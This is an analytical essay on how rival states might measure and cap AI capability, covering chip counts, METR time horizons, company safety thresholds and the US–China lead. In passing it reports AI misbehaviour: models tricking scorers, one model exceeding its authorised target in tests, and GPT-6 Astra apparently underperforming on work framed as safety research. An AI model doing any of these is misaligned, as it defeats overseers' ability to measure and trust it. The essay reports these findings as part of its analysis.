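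Frozen stocks would at least keep their size in H100-equivalents, but this unit can miss growth in capability, much as missile counts did once MIRVs let one missile carry several warheads. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it makes for Google rose by about 65 percent in number but doubled in computing power, because the newer chips were more powerful. Counting H100-equivalents corrects for that, as counting equivalent megatons did for bombs of different sizes, but it does not fully correct for changes in how the chips are used. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year when plain computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and on the links between chips, which a count of operations per second leaves out.

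The MIRI draft defines an H100-equivalent by operations per second and, for small clusters, adds a limit on memory. A national ceiling defined by operations alone would let a state replace old chips with new ones of equal speed and more memory, and so run more agents without breaking the rule. If better algorithms also make a model of given quality about three times cheaper to run each year, as *The Price of Progress* suggests, hardware and software together would increase agent work roughly 14-fold a year. A chip register would not show whether that capacity was being used to write advertisements or to search a rival's networks for weaknesses.

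AI capability might keep growing even under a perfect freeze on hardware. Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could speed itself up with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, AI research consists of many tasks that all have to be done. Progress raises both the share of tasks that AI can perform and the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Progress speeds itself up only if both rise fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient at its tasks but humans must still do the rest, the humans become the bottleneck. If AI can do more kinds of task but no more work per chip, the same chips are spread over more tasks and total output soon stops growing.

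Tadepalli calculates how many times work per unit of compute and the share of tasks each double when the research effort behind them doubles. A value above one means that each round of progress supplies more than enough research effort for the next. For work per unit of compute, the estimate is the yearly growth in efficiency divided by the yearly growth in research staff, 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, which is barely above the threshold. For the share of tasks, it is 3.45. When Tadepalli varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, progress accelerated without limit in 49 percent of the simulations, a figure Tadepalli warns against reading as a probability. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which a freeze would make scarce, so a cap on chips may constrain progress more than the model implies.

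The result is too close to the threshold to tell whether an arms control cap on chips would hold AI capability roughly steady or only delay its growth. Efficiency progress is again the most important variable, and knowing its true value would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. The MIRI draft's ban on research is partly a hedge against efficiency progress, since the ban would be needed even if every chip were accounted for.

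The chip stock is still a better measure of security than training compute, because it reflects how much AI a state can run and inspectors can visit the chips. Both rivals could, in principle, hold the same number. For a bounded defensive job, such as checking a fixed body of software for flaws, there might even be a number of chips beyond which more would add nothing. Neither Harithas nor the MIRI draft names such a job. Harithas judges how many chips are enough by the size of the rival's largest cluster, while the MIRI draft judges how many are too many by the danger to everyone.

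Any national limit on chips is harder to accept because chips also have civilian uses. Warheads have none, so a superpower that gave up 10,000 of them lost no civilian capacity. The chips that could run a cyberattack also run software for banks, hospitals and laboratories, and their owners can switch them between civilian and military use in hours. A limit low enough to reassure a rival would restrict all of that civilian work, because any limit that spared it would also leave the military capacity in place.

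## Tested capability levels

Capability evaluations measure what AI can do more directly than a register of chips, which records only how much AI a state could run. Testers give a model a set of tasks and turn its scores into a capability level. If two governments could agree on the tasks, they could set a limit on what AI can do without guessing what AI systems will be able to do with a given number of FLOP in two years.

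### How a test yields a level

The best-known level of this kind is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human working time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

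METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires people with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, asks them to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model tools, runs it six times on each task and scores the attempts automatically. Reviewers check for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve can be written as

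P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the probability is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and AI systems usually finish them several times faster. The person in the comparison is new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and an experienced employee would often be faster. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

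Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

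Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon grew 2.4-fold but the 80 percent horizon grew only 1.4-fold. A general would probably want more than 80 percent reliability before relying on an AI system. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks and a few faulty ones would distort it. Extending the fitted curves gives a 99 percent horizon of about 20 seconds for Opus 4.6 and 45 seconds for the older Opus 4.5. The stronger model is unlikely to be less reliable on short tasks, so the curves are probably inaccurate that far from the 50 percent point.

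METR's latest results appeared in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of frontier models is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

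### The margin of error

If a treaty had banned models with a time horizon of more than eight hours, the best estimate for Opus 4.6 would have put it over the limit. Its owner could still have argued that it complied, because the confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

The interval is wide mainly because there are few long tasks. In a March analysis of its own modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, spanning one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. The choice of tasks alone often makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more had been timed with people; the times for the rest were estimates. METR now marks any measurement above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable. Its November update added much longer tasks, but timing a week-long task properly takes a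 person a week, and getting an average requires several people to do it.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating them as exact. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether a particular model exceeds a treaty limit.

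A model's measured capability level can also change because the test changes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR enlarged its test set from 170 tasks to 228, corrected some existing tasks and changed the software that runs the tests. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Similarly, a new definition of industry lowered the damage estimates of McNamara's staff in 1965. METR thinks the new set is better, and it probably is, but with an agreed limit of three hours, GPT-5 would have been legal under the old test set and illegal under the new one.

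Errors of this size matter most when a limit has to leave time to react. Suppose two governments want to keep AI below a horizon of L. Horizons double every d months, the governments need r months to test a model, argue about the result and act on it, and the measurement may be too low by a factor of m. The limit they write down can then be no higher than

L / (m × 2^(r/d)).

If L is a working week of 40 hours, d is 3.6 months, r is six months and m is two months, the limit is 6.3 hours. GPT-5.2 was close to that in December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has since reached about 40 hours. A limit with a reasonable safety margin would have had to take effect before most governments had any reason to think about it.

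### Levels that have consequences

A horizon is a general measure, and no government has attached a penalty to one. Proposals about national security usually start from specific AI capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, singles out three. The first is cyberattack on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, at a level that only states and a few highly skilled operators can manage today. The second is expert help with making dangerous pathogens. By 2025, the paper notes, some models without safeguards already did better than experts on many virology tests. The third is intelligence recursion, which the paper would treat as a reason for rivals to intervene. Its example is a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress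 only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

The leading AI companies list much the same capabilities in their safety frameworks, which commit them to certain precautions once a model reaches a given level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. In self-improvement, a model is at High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It is at Critical if it can do AI research fully on its own, or if, for several months, a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework includes a level at which AI could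 replace any team of Google researchers working to improve AI, at about the same cost.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation of that research must be a plausible cause. Both companies are worried about the same feedback loop, but OpenAI set its upper threshold at a fivefold speed-up and Anthropic set its threshold at a twofold one. Two rival governments would have to agree on one number, and neither framework includes a calculation for choosing it.

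Test results are only part of the evidence for these decisions. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated the model's time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes and judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessor, partly because the result fit the existing trend. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, but the estimate was precise enough for this judgement because both ends were far from anything METR considered dangerous. The same judgement would require a more precise estimate for a model closer to a threshold.

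The frameworks also address a different danger from the one a rival state faces. Companies add safeguards to stop customers from misusing a model, or to stop the model from acting outside its instructions. OpenAI, for example, tested whether models faced with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The result should reassure OpenAI's customers, but it would do little to reassure a foreign government, which worries about what the model could do on its owner's orders.

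### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Within about a week in November 2026, Anthropic and Cotra gave three different answers to whether the company had met its threshold, though all were applying the same sentence. In a securities filing at the start of the month, Anthropic wrote that it might imminently meet the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra read the policy alongside a new outside assessment and concluded that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

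METR's outside assessment could not settle the matter because the threshold is within its margin of error. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated a speed-up of about twofold, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the material could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, and it would apply much more strongly if the reader were a rival state, which would then have to accept the verdict with even less of the evidence.

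Counting expectations makes sense for a company deciding when to take precautions, because waiting for proof could mean waiting too long. Between rivals, the same rule invites abuse, because inspectors cannot measure expectations held in people's heads and internal forecasts. A government that wants to keep going can forecast slow progress at its own laboratories, and one that wants a pretext for sabotage can forecast fast progress at its rival's. A treaty that counted only what inspectors observe would avoid this problem, but they would detect an acceleration only after it had begun.

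Any threshold defined as a speed has a further problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale with equal units, unlike temperature, where each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. On a scale with unequal units, "twice as fast" may only mean that the units have become easier. Fithian (2026) gives an example in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a re-analysis of 228 METR tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

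The size of the speed-up also depends on which quantity is measured. The rate METR reported comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one. Cotra works backwards from that rate to estimate how much research labour has sped up. Capability depends on compute as well as algorithms, so if it advances twice as fast because of software alone, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. If both matter equally, research labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because good ideas become harder to find, and Anthropic's staff put their gain at about twelve. A treaty limit of a "threefold speed-up" would therefore be exceeded several times over if it applied to research labour,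 but not exceeded at all if it applied to capability.

Testing whether a model can do a fixed task, such as taking over a well-defended network, avoids the problem of units because the answer does not depend on the scale used to measure progress. Saturation does not require equal units either. If a state can gain almost nothing by going beyond a*, that remains true however one stretches the scale above a*. But saturation does require a list of the jobs that matter, because models rank differently on different jobs. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering against Fable's 167. If the two models belonged to different countries, each country could cite a measure on which the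 other was ahead.

### Agreeing the line in advance

A milder idea, discussed in 2026, is to define thresholds for automated AI research before anyone reaches them and to slow only the riskiest work once a model passes one. This is attractive because both sides would negotiate the wording before either knew whom it would restrict first. Ordinary use of AI could continue, as could research that did not hand more of the work to AI, so stopping would be less disruptive than under a cap on chips.

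Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of a related idea, a voluntary halt when tests detect a hazardous capability such as hacking or autonomous operation. They argue that militaries want these capabilities and that, without a way to verify the halt, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. The argument is strong for cyberattack, because the military wants the very capability that would trigger the halt. It is weaker for autonomous AI research, because a state that loses control of it endangers itself. But Hendrycks and colleagues also expect officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is falling behind. In that case, the shared danger would not be enough to make anyone slow down.

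Even two governments that wanted to slow down would need to agree on whether AI had reached the threshold, and in November 2026 the answer depended on how they defined it. Under a definition based on speed, Anthropic had met its threshold, at least by expectation. A definition based on independent work could have given the opposite answer. One of METR's newer tests asked models to design evaluations for AI, a routine task for AI researchers, and METR's employees found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both findings can be true, since AI can speed up a researcher enormously without being able to choose what to work on. Negotiators would choose the definition based on speed if they wanted early warning, or the one based on independent work if they wanted few false alarms.

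### When a test fills up

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in small, unfamiliar environments that resemble simple video games. The player has to work out the rules of each one. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard setup.

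If negotiators had in March chosen a score of 50 percent as a distant warning line, a model would have passed it within eight months. Once models reach a perfect score, the test can no longer be used to compare them. A graph of the scores would then level off, much like McNamara's curve of damage to Soviet industry. His curve flattened because additional warheads added little damage, whereas ARC-AGI-3 scores level off because the test has a limited number of environments, even though models can keep improving at everything else.

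Testers can respond by adding harder tasks, as METR has done, but this changes what a given level means, as it did for GPT-5's horizon. The parties then have to renegotiate what the old number corresponds to on the new test. If a treaty kept the old tasks, the level would keep its meaning for a year or so, but after that the test would no longer measure anything useful. Missile counts had a mild version of this problem after MIRVs, but inspectors could still recover the old meaning by counting warheads, whereas there is no agreed equivalent of the warhead for a general test of reasoning.

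Governments could also dispute which of GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores counts. The gap of nearly 30 points came from the setup around the model, not the model itself. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 79 percent. A government trying to stay under a ceiling would insist on the standard setup, while its rival would want the one on which the model performs best. Smaller changes may also affect results. When METR ran the same tasks with two sets of testing software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes on one and 164 on the other, though the intervals were wide enough that chance could explain the difference.

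A test result establishes a minimum for a model's capability, based on the tools and effort the testers used. The owner can later connect the model to better tools, let it work longer or train it further. Inspectors who approve a model in spring would therefore have to test it again in autumn, even if nobody has announced a new model.

The published levels also leave out some models that matter. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Laboratories also use models internally before, or instead of, releasing them. A regulator may be able to tolerate the delay in measuring these models, because most of the public cannot use them. A rival state has more reason to worry, because an unreleased model may be used to design the next generation or help an intelligence service.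 A model may also recognise a test or perform below its ability. For example, OpenAI found in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in coding work presented as safety research, against about 16 percent when the work was presented as capabilities research.

Tests can also overstate capability, because those that a computer can score leave out much of what makes real work hard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met its standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same point with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside the companies. Converting index scores into METR horizons gives a frontier figure of 26.7 hours at 80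 percent success for September 2026. OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter.

That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it compares the best model from any company with the ones OpenAI was using. When Naam compares like with like, the ratio falls to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The conversion from index to horizon is also an extrapolation, and Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be well ahead of both. But even a tenfold gap would matter to a planner. A state that used test scores to set its limits and plan its defences might sabotage a rival over a system that could not yet do the feared job, or rely on AI that fails in use. Some military jobs are closer to the tests than office work is. A program can often check whether a computer break-in succeeded, so a cyber test may predict real performance better than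 a test of research judgement does.

### Dangerous levels and sufficient levels

Most of the levels above mark the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Such a level can serve as a ceiling or a trigger, and two states could in principle both stay below it, but it does not set a floor for how much capability is enough. A state has enough if its own level, a, keeps it safe against every level b that its rival can reach, and no published threshold includes b. For example, whether a model can break into a hardened network depends on the network and the state's own level a.

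A country might have a model that scores well above every company's threshold for dangerous cyber capability and still have a vulnerable power grid. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that operators of such systems often leave known flaws unrepaired for years, because they cannot interrupt the service or because the supplier has gone out of business. A model that scored higher at finding flaws would not protect a grid that its operators cannot patch. Software that updates frequently, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to keep safe.

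The same skill may be both necessary for defence and dangerous. A state wants a model that is very good at finding flaws so that it can find those in its own networks before a rival does, but this skill is close to what the companies' frameworks define as dangerous. The state's floor for defence could therefore be above its rival's trigger, which would rule out a ceiling. Virology looks somewhat easier, since a state can deter an attack without a model that helps to make pathogens. Its vaccine researchers will still want much of the same knowledge, though. Autonomous AI research is harder, because a state's main security reason for having it is that the rival might get it first.

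A test of sufficiency would have to examine what a state wants to protect, such as its power grid. Testers could build a copy of the grid's control network, let the strongest available AI attack it, and record how much of the power supply continues. Unlike a general capability test, this test has a natural end, because a grid that keeps everyone supplied cannot do better. The result would apply only to attackers no stronger than the AI used in the test, so the testers would also need to know how far ahead a rival's AI might be.

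## The lead over a rival

A power grid that withstands today's best AI attacker is safe only until a rival has a better attacker. Strategists usually discuss this danger in terms of one country's lead over another. American officials and AI companies argue that the United States should stay ahead of China, and analysts measure the gap in months.

### Counting in months

A country's lead at a given test score is the time between the date its models reached that score and the later date its rival's did. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, publishes the comparisons needed to calculate this. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which makes the American lead about six months. In cyber tests, GLM-5.2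 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which makes the lead there about four months.

Measuring a lead in months avoids the problem of unequal units in capability scores, because rescaling a test does not change the date on which a model reached a given level. But for the same reason, a lead in months does not show how much more the leader's model can do. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview earned 57 percent of the available points and GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent. American models had improved so quickly that spring that a four-month lag meant a nearly threefold difference in score.

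Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so analysts fit a curve through many results. CAISI (2026) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by April, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

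P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fitted estimates of model ability and test difficulty to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then drew one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. The American line was about eight months ahead.

On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

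### Why the estimates disagree

On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. Some of the difference between this figure and CAISI's estimate of eight months comes from tests that have become too easy to show much of a lead. On three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI committed to its set of tests before it had the results, which makes its estimate more credible than the one based on DeepSeek's selection, although CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments.

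In the same month, Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent and described it as near parity, Caixin Global (2026) reported. A gap that is small in percentage terms can still take months to close. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, eight points are about 5 percent of GPT-5's score of 150. Epoch AI calculates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points take about seven months.

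Epoch AI also uses this index to compare the two countries. It finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A newer Epoch AI figure, from May 2026, compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. It is a rough guide to the national gap because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Open-weight models have been four months, or eight points, behind on average since January 2026. If the leading models gained eight points in four months, they were improving by about 24 points a year, well above the earlier trend. Few models have come out since January, so this is only a hint that progress has sped up.

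The argument became louder in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. American policymakers had taken comfort from estimates of a lead of six to 12 months, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) explains. K3 took first place in a ranking of code for web pages, based on people's preferences. But it solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in a mathematics test on which, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, it was far behind the best Western models. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

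Estimates of the overall gap ranged from none to about six months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* gave its estimate in the headline. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 was at least four months behind and guessed six.

Cyber tests supported the larger estimates. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing institutes, measured how far models got in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The best American models also turned about 20 of 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while K3 turned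 none. These results are preliminary and come from only a few tests, but a rival government would care more about cyber capability than about web design.

All these estimates depend on when companies release their models. If the leader holds its best model back for k months before release and the follower holds its own back for j months, the true lead is the published lead plus k minus j. CAISI's figure of eight months covered only publicly released models, so it left out Mythos Preview. The institutes could download DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models and run them on their own computers, but that will become harder if, as Anthropic believes, Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private. A leader can also hold a model back deliberately to look less threatening, and a follower can train for well-known tests to look closer than it is.

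### The lead as a policy goal

In a speech in September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For technologies on which many others depend, such as advanced chips, Sullivan wanted to replace that rule with maintaining "as large of a lead as possible". The following month the administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

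The older rule was relative, but it set a target lead, so officials could tell when they had reached it. Sullivan's rule sets no target, so even a five-year lead would not satisfy it if a six-year lead were possible.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, again gave a figure for the lead. It argued that the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if it enforced tighter export controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic wanted so large a lead partly because the first country to build a model like Mythos Preview can search its rival's networks for weaknesses before the rival has anything similar. It also argued that better AI speeds up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so an early advantage can spread to other technologies. Finally, it worried that the Chinese Communist Party would use leading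 AI for repression and set rules for the technology that favour authoritarian governments.

Two further reasons concern safety. In a close race, companies may release models without careful testing, and governments may avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. A large lead would reduce that pressure. Anthropic also claims that a large lead would make safety talks with China more productive, because the United States would have more influence.

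Anthropic would profit from the chip restrictions it wants, because they would apply to its competitors. That doesn't make its reasons wrong, but none of them justifies a lead of 12 or 24 months in particular. Anthropic says that the competition has no finish line, and in its favourable scenario the American lead is still growing in 2028. Such arguments don't specify on which capabilities a country must lead, by how much or for how long, and Bauschard (2026) asks for these details in *The Race to What?*.

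The time a state needs to repair its software could determine how long a lead is enough. A state that has the best model for finding software flaws can use it to repair its own systems before its rival gets a similar one. If finding and installing the repairs takes r months, a lead of r months is enough for that job, and a longer one adds little. For some software, r may be short. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. For a power grid whose operators leave known flaws in place for years, even 24 months might be too little. Calendar time is a sensible unit here because the delay in installing repairs depends more on organisations than on AI.

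But the follower gets no such period to repair its own systems. China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay written after the announcement of Mythos, suggests a way to give it one. When a new model passes an agreed threshold, its owner would wait for a "defensive catch-up period", and China would promise to do the same if it took the lead. Anthropic's engineers could also use Mythos, up to a set limit, to check the code of important Chinese companies. China would get some of the defensive benefit without getting the model, but its companies would have to let American engineers look for flaws in their code, and the engineers would then know about any flaws they found.

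### The view from behind

The same essay argues that China has more reason to attempt sabotage the further behind it believes it is. A state that expects its rival to pull away has a shrinking opportunity to act, and it may prefer a risky operation now to a weaker position later. Anthropic instead expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Both could be right, since a weak state might avoid a war it expected to lose and still sabotage data centres to keep the gap from growing. Whether or not a lead in AI could ever overcome a nuclear arsenal, a government that fears it might will find a long lag harder to accept.

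Both sides argue from incentives, and neither offers evidence of how China has behaved at different distances from the frontier. Those incentives depend on how far behind Chinese leaders think China is, and published estimates of the lag for the same model have differed by months. A government that believed Fedasiuk would see little need for sabotage, while one that believed CAISI and expected American progress to accelerate might see a great need for it.

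*Before parity* directly contradicts Anthropic on safety talks. It argues that, if nuclear history is a guide, a credible conversation about controlling AI will have to wait until China has comparable capabilities. The talks on limiting strategic weapons fit that pattern, since the superpowers prepared for them when Soviet forces were catching up. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water fits less well, because the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when the two signed it.

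The two treaties dealt with different problems. The test ban addressed radioactive fallout, which harmed everyone, and did not limit the size of either arsenal. A follower that is far behind may still be willing to discuss a shared danger, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen. It has less reason to accept a ceiling on its own capability, because a ceiling imposed before it catches up could preserve the leader's advantage.

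### A lead that both sides accept

The United States and China cannot both be 12 months ahead of each other, but a lead can be stable if the follower accepts it. Let L be the American lead in months, m the smallest lead that the United States considers enough, and t the largest lag that China will tolerate. Both governments are satisfied when

m ≤ L ≤ t,

which is possible only if m is no larger than t. With Anthropic's lower figure, China would have to feel safe while a year behind. It might do so if it were confident that its submarines, missiles and power grid would survive anything American AI could do in that year. But then China's security would rest on those defences, and the level at which they were good enough would be a better sufficiency metric than the lead.

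Only parity, in which each country accepts a lag of up to t months, offers both countries the same terms. The limit t would be useful only if it were larger than the error in measuring the lead. For V4 Pro, the lead was estimated at two months or eight months, depending on the tests. If the two governments had agreed on a limit of four months, China could have cited the two-month estimate to show that the United States was within the limit, or the eight-month estimate to show that it was not.

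### The same lead at a faster pace

Even a lead that everyone measured correctly would change its meaning if AI progress sped up. If capability doubles every d months, a lead of L months multiplies the leader's capability relative to the follower's by

2^(L/d).

If capability doubles every four months, an eight-month lead is two doublings, or a factor of 4. If it doubles every two months, the same lead is a factor of 16. This calculation needs a quantity that can double, and the most convenient is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since, which correspond to doubling times of 7.6 and 3.6 months.

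| Lead | Doubling every 7.6 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4× | 2× | 4× |
| 8 months | 2.1× | 4× | 16× |
| 12 months | 3× | 8× | 64× |
| 24 months | 9× | 64× | 4,096× |

The largest factors call for some caution, because a model that can complete tasks 4,096 times as long is not 4,096 times as useful to an army. Still, a lead can shrink in months while the gap in capability grows. Mowshowitz made this point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, although "the months are denser now". To keep a factor of 4, a government would need an eight-month lead at the slower of the two rates in the example and a four-month lead at the faster one.

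If only the leader speeds up, a lead calculated from past dates is shorter than the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the follower is eight months behind, and the leader doubles its pace while the follower continues as before. A year later, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old pace and the follower has made 12. The follower has now reached the level the leader had ten months earlier, so analysts would report a ten-month lead. But at its own pace, the follower needs 20 months to reach the leader's present level. If capability doubled every four months at the old pace, the leader's advantage has grown from a factor of 4 to a factor of 32.

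### Is progress accelerating?

The best evidence that a leader has sped up comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. That would shorten a doubling time of four months to two months.

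Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

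When METR included models from other developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. With an initial doubling time of four months, a speed-up of 1.4 raises the factor for an eight-month lead from 4 to about 7, while a speed-up of 2 raises it to 16.

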